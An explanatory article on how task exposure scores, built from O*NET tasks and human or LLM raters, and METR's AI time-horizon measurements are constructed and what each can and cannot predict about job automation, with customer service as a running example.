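# Task exposure scores and AI time horizons as predictors of job automation

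## What the two measures are meant to predict

Economists and AI researchers use two kinds of measurement to forecast which work artificial intelligence will take over. An exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, under a stated rule. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Neither measures employment, and drawing conclusions about jobs from either takes several further steps that depend on costs, customers and employers as well as the technology.

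### Occupations, tasks and the O*NET database

An occupation is a category of job, such as customer service representative, and a task is one item of work within it. The standard list of tasks for US occupations is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a Department of Labor database. Its entry for customer service representatives has 13 tasks, including giving customers information by telephone or in person, keeping records of each contact, referring unresolved grievances to another department, and reviewing insurance policies to see whether they cover a loss. The list describes the occupation as a whole, and hardly any representative does all 13 tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs, finds that 15% of representatives work in retail and 12% at insurance carriers, and a shop's returns desk has no insurance policies to review.

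The full O*NET database holds 18,838 task statements, each tied to exactly one occupation. O*NET's *Task Statements* file defines a core task as one that scores at least 67% on relevance to the job and averages at least 3.0 out of 5 on importance; the rest are supplemental. The ratings come from people who do the job and from occupational experts. According to the database's change log, *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release refreshed task ratings for 205 occupations, while 912 have data from workers and experts. An exposure score may therefore compare this year's AI with a job description that is several years old.

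### The task model

Researchers score tasks because whole occupations turned out to be a poor unit of analysis. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could fully automate each of 70 occupations, then used regression to extend the answers to the rest. They put about half of US employment at high risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues repeated the analysis with survey data on what individual workers do, and put only 9% at high risk across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The research group Epoch AI, which reviewed these studies, cites secretaries and software engineers as occupations that survived even though technology dramatically changed their tasks.

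The theory behind this goes back to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They classified work as routine if someone could write down the rules for doing it. Computers did routine work cheaply and replaced the people doing it, but they made people more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. Later AI blurred the distinction by doing tasks that economists had classified as nonroutine.

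Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the idea into a general model, and *Tasks at work* (2025), a handbook chapter by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, gives a recent version. Producing anything takes many tasks, and firms assign each one to the kind of worker or machine that has the advantage at it. A new technology matters because it changes this assignment. Automation moves a task from people to machines. This is called substitution, because the machine does work that an employer would otherwise have paid a person to do. Under augmentation, the person keeps the task and does it faster or better. Technology can also create new tasks for people, as computer-assisted design did.

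The chapter estimates the size of these effects using data on 500 groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose 8.5% and its hours rose 26%. Because these figures compare groups, they leave out any boost automation gave everyone's pay by making goods cheaper. They also come from the era of office software and industrial robots, and language models may not produce the same ratios.

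What happens to jobs depends on the work that remains. The arithmetic for a call centre is short:

workers needed = customer contacts × human hours per contact ÷ hours per worker

Suppose a contact centre has 100 representatives who spend half their time on routine inquiries. If AI takes all of the routine inquiries and the number of contacts stays the same, the centre needs 50 people. If cheaper and quicker service doubles the number of contacts, it needs 100 again. Demand matters for augmentation too. A tool that lets each representative handle 25% more chats cuts the need from 100 people to 80, unless customers start to ask for more. So whether AI substitutes for workers or augments them does not by itself determine whether they benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tool which augments people can lower their real wages where demand for the task is inelastic, meaning that customers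 buy little more of it when it gets cheaper.

### Five events, from capability to wages

People often confuse five events: AI can do a task, a worker uses it, the task passes to AI, employers hire fewer people for the job, and wages change. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) similarly treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. Each can happen without the next. Customer service is a useful example because researchers have studied it at every stage.

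Eloundou and colleagues built a score of occupations' exposure to language models, based roughly on whether a system like ChatGPT could halve the time a task takes. Customer service representatives fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations on this score, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a monthly tracker of employment by age and AI exposure. The score is a judgement about what the technology could do, and it doesn't depend on whether any call centre has bought it.

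A worker who has a capable tool may ignore it or lose time using it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where an AI assistant made suggestions to customer service agents. In the lowest of five skill groups, using the assistant cut response times by about 12%. In the highest group, it lengthened them by about 9%, and customers became 3.5 percentage points more likely to get in touch again within ten minutes. A survey of AI use would count both groups as users. The trade publication CMSWire cites a 2026 measure from the AI company Anthropic that draws on observed use. It ranks customer service representatives second among all occupations, with more than 70% of their tasks exposed.

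In another Alibaba experiment, run in August 2024 on the company's shopping site Taobao, an AI agent handled eligible chats itself, with human staff stepping in where needed. People handled the rest from start to finish. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The AI substituted for workers on individual chats, but workers who gave up part of their regular load spent the freed time on chats the AI could not take, and service on those chats improved.

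A firm hands a task to AI for good when that is cheaper overall. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, the switch pays when the AI's cost, plus an allowance for unreliability, broken rules and damage to reputation, falls below the person's cost plus an allowance for human error, absence and turnover. Suppose an AI agent processes a refund for 20 cents but gets one in fifty wrong, at $100 a mistake. Each refund then costs $2.20 on average. A representative on the US median wage of $21.53 an hour who spends five minutes on a refund costs $1.79 in wages, and keeps the work unless human mistakes add more than 41 cents. If the AI's error rate fell to one in a hundred, its cost would drop to $1.20 and the firm would switch, but the task's exposure score would be the same in both cases.

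The fourth event, weaker hiring, can happen without dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects US employment of customer service representatives to fall from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035, partly because of continued automation of their tasks. Employers can make that reduction, about 14,000 jobs a year, by leaving unfilled a small share of the roughly 289,500 openings that arise each year as people leave for other work or retire. Payroll data are consistent with this. On the Stanford dashboard, employment of customer service representatives has dropped noticeably among workers aged 22 to 30 since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and has grown among older workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies young workers across all the exposed occupations and attributes the gap mainly to reduced hiring and very little to job losses. The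 paper describes this pattern without claiming that AI caused it.

Wages come last and are the hardest to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment so far has been in employment, not base pay. But an occupation's pay can hold steady while the people who leave it do worse. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs followed former call-centre workers in middle-income countries for *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. It found that half of those who moved went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8% reached technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Median pay in an occupation can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if employers stop hiring 22-year-olds at the bottom of the scale.

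### What each measure can rank

An exposure score ranks occupations at one date. Customer service representatives score high and home health aides score low, which is a reason to expect AI to matter sooner or more in call centres than in home care. The scores do not measure how many months or years sooner. Epoch AI reviewed the methods in use up to 2023 and found that only expert surveys produced dates, while the others gave relative ratings. In one such survey, from 2022, the median guess of 738 AI researchers was that AI would be technically able to do every task of a truck driver or a retail salesperson within ten years. That forecast can be checked because it has a deadline, which an exposure score lacks.

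Unlike exposure scores, time horizons show a trend over time but do not rank occupations. Each AI system gets one number, and researchers usually summarise the trend across successive systems as a doubling time. If the best systems had a horizon of four hours and it doubled every four months, they would reach 32 hours, most of a working week, within a year. Using this trend to rank occupations would require knowing how long the tasks in each job take and how closely they resemble the tasks in the test. The task file in O*NET has no field for duration, and many of the tasks it lists have no definite length. For example, "Keep records of customer interactions or transactions" describes a standing duty with no start or finish.

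Horizons also depend on the chosen success rate, and the two are related through log-odds. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% success rate gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The log-odds are about 1.4 at 80%, where the odds are 4, and about −1.4 at 20%. The logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds x back into a probability. It is S-shaped, steep around 50% and nearly flat close to 0 and 100%. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person four hours, and its log-odds fall by 0.7 each time the task length doubles. This 0.7 is the success-duration slope, which measures how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. The agent then succeeds on about 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours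 and its 80% horizon is one hour.

Which measure predicts better depends on the target. If the target is which jobs change first, one can rank occupations by exposure score and later check whether the high scorers show more AI use or weaker hiring than the low scorers. Time horizons cannot be tested this way until someone estimates task lengths for each occupation. If the target is when, a horizon trend is testable because it implies a date by which AI should manage work of a given length. Exposure scores carry no dates, so they cannot be tested on timing.

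Neither measure can predict the number of jobs on its own. That also requires the rest of the call-centre formula, especially how many more customers there will be when service gets cheaper, and the location of the jobs. Revelio Labs puts global call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after a decline that began in high-income countries. Yet in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), J.C. Punongbayan writes that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and does much more than answer telephones, is still expanding. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that one reason is that firms can trade labour across countries more easily when AI eases the language barrier. If Harrington is right, the same tool can reduce the work of a representative in Ohio and shift some of it to one in Manila, although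 both have the same tasks and so the same exposure score.

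## How a task exposure score is made

Most exposure scores now in use are based on a procedure from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimates how much US work could go faster with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the journal *Science* published a version in 2024. The researchers took a list of tasks, labeled each one, and averaged the labels for each occupation, making a choice at each step that affects the result.

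### The list and the rule

The task list came from a release of O*NET with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. The study also used O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader descriptions that several occupations share. A shared activity can include work that an LLM helps with to very different degrees. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who emails order confirmations, and an LLM can help far more with the emails.

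For each item, a rater decides whether access to an LLM would cut the time it takes by at least half at equivalent quality. Quality is equivalent if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The rater imagines a worker of average skill with a laptop and the usual software. The imagined LLM handles only text, takes in up to 2,000 words, and has no information from the past year unless the worker supplies it. This was a description of the AI of early 2023. The labels are:

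- **E0, no exposure.** The LLM would not halve the time, or the quality would drop. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as demonstrations in person, belong here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot alone would halve the time. Typical cases are drafting text or code, translating, and summarising a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The chatbot alone would not be enough, but the rater can easily imagine software built on it that would halve the time, for instance by searching a company's own records or fetching recent facts.

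A further label, E3, marks tasks that need image capabilities, and the authors merged it with E2 in their analysis.

When a customer service representative reviews an insurance policy to see whether it covers a loss, the task is probably E1 if the policy fits into 2,000 words and E2 if it is longer. Some of the examples given to raters apply E2 more generously. Prescribing medication is E2 for an allergist because an LLM could suggest diagnoses and write up the prescription, although a doctor must still decide. Negotiating a contract is E2 because both sides could type in their positions and let an LLM settle the dispute, although many people would have to agree to work that way. A task can therefore be labeled E2 even if nobody expects to hand it over to a machine.

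Eloundou and colleagues describe the 50% threshold as somewhat arbitrary. They picked it because raters could apply it easily, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. The threshold also discards information. A tool that saves 45% of the time on a task adds nothing to the task's exposure score, while tools that save 55% and 95% count the same, although only the last comes close to replacing the person who does the task.

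### Human raters and GPT-4

Both people and GPT-4 applied the rule. The authors labelled the activities that plainly need strength or dexterity, and contractors labelled the rest, along with a subset of the tasks. The contractors had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they had a good idea of what an LLM could do. They were less able to judge the jobs, and mostly did not know which occupations the activities came from. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled every task in every occupation. The authors reworded its instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own labels.

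People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. But both gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation was 0.22. On whether a task had any exposure, E1 or E2, they agreed 82.1% of the time, where chance would give about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. So they largely agreed about which tasks LLMs might ever speed up, but agreed only slightly more than chance would predict about which tasks a chatbot could already speed up without help. About a quarter of GPT-4's labels changed when it was given slightly different instructions.

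Ratings by people and GPT-4 tended to differ for three kinds of work: tasks such as meetings, where using an LLM would require several people to change their habits; tasks such as counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgement; and tasks that older software already does, such as making reservations.

### Three scores from the same labels

To get from labels to an occupation's score, Eloundou and colleagues added up the labels in three ways, which differ only in the credit they give to software that someone would still have to build:

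direct score = share of tasks labelled E1

half-credit score = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

full-credit score = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Other papers often call these α, β and ζ. "GPTs are GPTs" uses the half-credit score by default, and so does most later research.

Here is how it works for a made-up physiotherapist with five tasks.

| Task | Label | Share of the task list | Share of working time |
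|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to referring doctors | E1 | 20% | 10% |
| Write exercise sheets for patients | E1 | 20% | 10% |
| Search the clinic's records | E2 | 20% | 10% |
| Treat patients by hand | E0 | 20% | 40% |
| Demonstrate exercises in person | E0 | 20% | 30% |

If every task counts equally, the direct score is 0.4, the half-credit score is 0.5 and the full-credit score is 0.6. Weighting tasks by the time they take lowers the half-credit score to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. Eloundou and colleagues had no data on how long tasks take. For many of their results, they gave O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the three desk tasks were supplemental and the other two were core, the half-credit score would be 2.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.36.

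The paper's best-known result, from 2023, uses the half-credit score. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed to LLMs, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. An occupation counts as at least half exposed if it scores 0.5 or more, so one in which every task is E2 qualifies, as does one in which half the tasks are E1 and the rest have no exposure. The result depends heavily on the credit for E2. With the same human labels, the 19% becomes about 3% on the direct score and up to 49% on the full-credit score.

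Jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree averaged 0.47 on the half-credit score from human raters, while jobs that require no formal credential averaged 0.10, the reverse of the pattern in older worries about factory work. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores by broad occupational group and got 0.069 for construction and extraction and 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

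### Counting hours instead of tasks

Barbers had fairly high exposure in the 2023 scores, which Eloundou and colleagues found curious. An LLM could help with several of the tasks listed for barbers, but barbers spend most of the day cutting hair. Weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings made little difference to the overall results, but importance is a poor stand-in for time, since barbers rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as very important.

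*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much time workers spend on nearly 18,000 tasks by multiplying how many times a day each task comes up by how long it takes each time. O*NET surveys workers about frequency, with answers from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", and the researchers converted those answers into times per day. O*NET has no data on duration, so they had a language model compare pairs of tasks and pick the one that takes longer to do once. They then used linear programming, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of constraints, to get durations that fit those comparisons and make the total time spent on tasks in each occupation equal a normal working day.

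Weighting tasks by estimated working time can change exposure scores substantially. Core and supplemental weights give massage therapists an exposure of 44%, because their task list includes drawing up treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. The new estimate is that those tasks take 16% of a therapist's working time. Measured exposure falls for most occupations but rises for the most exposed, because the exposed work in those jobs tends to be long stretches of analysis, research or writing. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations are replaced, and the list shifts from clerical jobs towards analytical ones.

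The durations are estimated from a language model's comparisons of which task takes longer, and the calculation assumes that how often a task comes up is unrelated to how long it takes. The researchers checked their estimates against worker data for only some occupations. Massage therapists clearly spend most of the day massaging people, though, so the direction of that correction is reliable even if the 16% is inaccurate. Weighting also matters for older scores. Five of the ten earlier weighting methods that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list do not measure time.

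### Scores built before ChatGPT

Four earlier scores are still in use, each based on a different kind of evidence. Frey and Osborne extended AI researchers' judgments of 70 occupations to all the others, using nine O*NET ratings of things that machines then did badly. Epoch AI groups these ratings under perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. The more an occupation needed these abilities, the safer from automation it looked.

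Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their exposure score on abilities instead of tasks. In the version that researchers mostly use, people recruited online judged how closely ten applications of AI relate to the abilities that O*NET lists for each job. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the published scores for 774 occupations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1 means that an occupation's exposure is well above average, not that AI can do all of the job.

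Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from patents and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. If many AI patents are about detecting defects, an occupation whose tasks include detecting defects gets a high score. The method doesn't require raters and works just as easily with patents for robots or ordinary software, but it measures what inventors patent, which can differ from what works in practice.

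Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock came closest to the 2023 procedure. They wrote 23 questions about whether a piece of work suits machine learning and had crowdworkers answer them for O*NET's work activities. The average scores for occupations range only from 2.60 to 3.55 on a five-point scale, so small differences in the answers can move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

These scores often disagree. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and those of Felten and colleagues. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations with high scores on Webb's robot measure tended to have low LLM exposure, other things equal. Part of the disagreement is reasonable because the scores measure exposure to different technologies. Frey and Osborne treated creativity as a barrier to automation,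 which was reasonable in 2013. Ten years later, the human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* put writers and authors at 82.5% on the half-credit score.

### The same rubric with a different rater

Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same tasks and the 2023 rubric to three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Only the rater differed, so changes in technology cannot explain the differences in scores. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and pairs of models gave the same label to between 57% and 73% of tasks. According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account by Yin's own university, Northwestern, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51%. Claude 4.5 ranks accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them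 much lower. Yin and colleagues also found that the choice of rater could change the sign of an estimated effect in research on jobs.

The disagreement is largest for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The models agree much more on work that is purely physical or purely linguistic. Lund and colleagues think this is because supervision and mixed work depend on judgement, relationships and knowledge that people can't easily put into words, all of which a task list leaves out. There may also be a simpler reason. The time saved on a task that is part desk work and part physical work may be close to half, which is the threshold, so a small difference in the estimate changes the label.

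The rubric may be part of the cause. Raters must picture the most powerful OpenAI model, but one limited to 2,000 words of text. The most powerful model was GPT-4 in early 2023 and a much stronger one by the time of the new ratings. One rater might apply the word limit while another simply pictures the most powerful model available. The rubric's wording was also tuned for GPT-4, and nobody retuned it for later models.

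Other researchers got much more consistent results with different rubrics. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses three models to rate how feasible it would be for AI to learn each task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for each attempt. The main model's ratings correlate with each of the other two models' ratings at about 0.97 across occupations and 0.87 to 0.90 across individual tasks. Schaal used a rubric based on general reasons why some work is hard for AI, such as scarce training data, and found correlations above 0.8 among reasoning models and a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 scores. LLM raters can evidently be consistent when the question is clear enough. But correlations only compare rankings, so two models can rank jobs identically even if one gives every job a much higher score. Models that learned from much the same text may also share the same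 mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

Yin and colleagues' more basic objection is that the approach is circular, because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. They recommend that any study using such scores report results from several models. That would show how much the results depend on the rater, but not which rater is right.

### Ratings that start from evidence

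One response is to give the rater evidence. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) gave three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models passages from more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts about what AI does in practice, along with O*NET survey data on working conditions, such as how much face-to-face contact a job involves. Raising the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels without this material and less than 1.6% with it.

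Stable answers can still be wrong, so the researchers also checked quality. When the two methods labeled a task differently, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label over 72% of the time. At the occupation level, the new scores also matched observed use of Claude slightly better. These are reasonable signs of improvement, but news coverage of AI includes a lot of promotion and covers some occupations much more than others.

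The same three researchers later built a larger index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), using seven open-weight models to rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The models rated each task's exposure to a current AI agent that can browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts, instead of to the chatbot of 2023. Each model first splits a task into two to five parts and bases the label on the part that takes the most time, so that an LLM's help with a small part can't make the whole task count as exposed. The researchers weight each occupation's tasks by estimated time, and one version of the index also adjusts the mix of models to fit observed use of Claude.

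The larger study weakens the case for adding evidence, because retrieved passages and other added context mainly changed the overall level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. The largest difference from the 2023 scores came from the credit given to E2, the tasks that need software or connections to company systems that do not exist yet, rather than from what AI can do. With half credit for E2, as in 2023, the usage-adjusted index counts fewer exposed workers than the old scores, and with no credit it counts more. This fits the change in the imagined AI, since a current agent can do alone some tasks that needed special software in 2023.

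Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give software that nobody has built. The right amount depends on what the score is for. A government planning retraining courses for the next decade might give full credit, while a firm deciding what to buy this year has little reason to give any.

### The US government's categories

The 2023 scores are still widely used despite all this. Lund and colleagues found them in studies of Denmark and the United Kingdom, which first required matching American occupations to a different classification. They also report that policy papers mostly ignore the newer methods. On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gave exposure scores official standing in the United States.

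BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The agency combines three theoretical scores, from Felten and colleagues, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), and Eisfeldt and colleagues, with two measures of observed use, from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. For each source, BLS ranks the occupations from 0 to 1. *GPTs are GPTs* has six versions of its score, three from people and three from GPT-4, and BLS ranks occupations on all six and uses the median to avoid choosing among them. It then takes the median rank across the theoretical scores and the median across the usage measures, and an algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians.

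Ranking occupations removes differences in how generous raters are, but it also discards the absolute level of exposure. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the ranks would stay the same. A "very high" occupation is therefore one that scores high compared with others.

Three of the five sources depend on the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, so the sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the rubric with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as the rater. Anthropic's measure counts Claude's use on a task only if the 2023 ratings already marked the task as exposed. All the theoretical sources assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier. BLS lists the age of the data as a limitation. It also warns that a category does not forecast employment, wages, productivity or adoption, or estimate how many workers AI will replace.

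BLS's projections show why the warning is needed. The trade publication TechInformed counts 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, in the "very high" category. They include customer service representatives, whose numbers BLS expects to shrink by 2035, and web developers, whose numbers it expects to grow by nearly 4%.

### Whether a job is a list of tasks

Except for Frey and Osborne's, which starts from judgments about whole occupations, every score described so far breaks an occupation into parts, rates each part separately, and combines the ratings. BLS notes that all five of its sources treat the parts as independent. Eloundou and colleagues questioned this approach in their own 2023 paper: "It is unclear to what extent occupations can be entirely broken down into tasks". A task list may leave out skills that people need to do a job well but nobody writes down. Some tasks can't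 start until others are finished, and a single task may contain steps that an LLM can do and steps that it can't. Eloundou and colleagues accept that most of their analysis fails if the breakdown doesn't describe how people really work.

Defenders of the scores reply that nobody offered them as forecasts. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt LLMs, and wrote that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity or automation. Lund and colleagues, who otherwise criticize how people use the scores, call them signals rather than forecasts. This is a good answer to the complaint that an exposed occupation has not lost jobs, because layoffs also depend on employers, prices and customers.

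Saying that exposure scores only measure what is feasible is a weaker answer to the objection that a job is more than a list of tasks. The claim that an LLM could halve the time on 40% of a job's tasks is about feasibility, and it can be wrong today if those tasks only make sense in combination with the others. Suppose an LLM drafts a supervisor's staff appraisals in half the time, but writing them was how the supervisor learned what to say in the next meeting. The label is correct for the appraisals, but the supervisor saves less time than the score implies.

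Eloundou and colleagues set the threshold for their 2023 scores at a 50% time saving, partly because they expected firms to adopt LLMs soonest where the gains were considerable. The scores therefore imply a prediction about which tasks workers will hand to AI first, and data on AI use can test it.

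## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon is based on trials in which AI agents attempt a set of tasks and pass or fail, whereas an exposure score is based on someone's opinion of what AI could do. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The method still depends partly on opinion, because researchers choose the tasks and have to guess how long a person would need for some of the longest ones.

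### Tasks, people and agents

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software work, and a program scores each result. Sixty-six are single steps that take a developer 30 seconds or less, such as saying which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, an existing set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.

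METR timed paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted each task. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If two people finish in 4 and 9 hours, the task counts as 6 hours long, the square root of 4 × 9. Failed attempts don't count, which matters little for the single steps, where nearly everyone succeeded, but people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

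Each AI agent then attempts each task about eight times. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it run commands, read the results and carry on until it submits an answer. For tasks that produce a score instead of a pass or fail, the researchers set a pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

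Kwa and colleagues chose human time as the scale because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare, and each benchmark stops being informative once models score close to 100%. Human time allows models from 2019 and 2025 to be measured on the same scale. The scale works only if longer tasks are harder for AI, which was true of the tasks they studied. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates.

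### From pass rates to a horizon

For each agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

log-odds of success = slope × log₂(50% horizon ÷ task length)

The slope is the success-duration slope from the call-centre discussion, the fall in log-odds for each doubling of task length. The fitted horizon and slope are the values that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks are grouped into families, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Every attempt affects the result, whatever the task's length, and an agent can have a six-hour horizon even if the suite has no six-hour task.

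The average slope on the original tasks was about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Suppose an agent with that slope has a 50% horizon of 8 hours. An 80% success rate means log-odds of 1.39, so the task has to be shorter by 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 doublings. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 hours. The same curve gives the agent an 86% chance on a one-hour task, 65% on a four-hour task, 35% on a 16-hour task and 20% on one that would fill a 40-hour week. (Some of METR's formulas use natural logarithms, and there the same slope is 0.87. Anyone who puts 0.6 into them gets an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, which is wrong.)

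Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, in line with this example. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The ratio was 5.5. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, which METR first estimated at 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14.

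Part of the gap between newer models' 50% and 80% horizons comes from the fitted curve rather than from unusual carelessness on short tasks. In a note on modelling choices that METR (2026) published in March, Alexander Barry edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A logistic curve assigns a probability near zero to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the whole fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

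Barry also tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best. If all models do share one slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and publishing both adds no information about an individual model. This result also weakens a 2025 check by Kwa and colleagues, who found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. Both figures come from the same fitted curves, so they were likely to agree.

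### What the number does not mean

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean that an agent works alone for eight hours.

Separate tasks don't add up to one longer task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. By the same reasoning, an eight-hour shift in a call centre is a five-minute task done about a hundred times. Automating a job made of short, separate tasks therefore doesn't require AI with a long time horizon. Long horizons matter for work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who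 remembers the earlier fixes.

An employer also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. In the worked example, the agent fails about one in seven one-hour tasks, and whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be. The failures are not spread evenly across tasks either. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which was close to its horizon at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore closer to a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't than to an even chance on each one, and an employer can't tell from the horizon which tasks the agent can do.

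METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take capable people who have never seen the project before, like new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters with a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, an eight-hour horizon may correspond to between 27 and 96 minutes of work for an experienced employee.

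### The record since March 2025

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) over those six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

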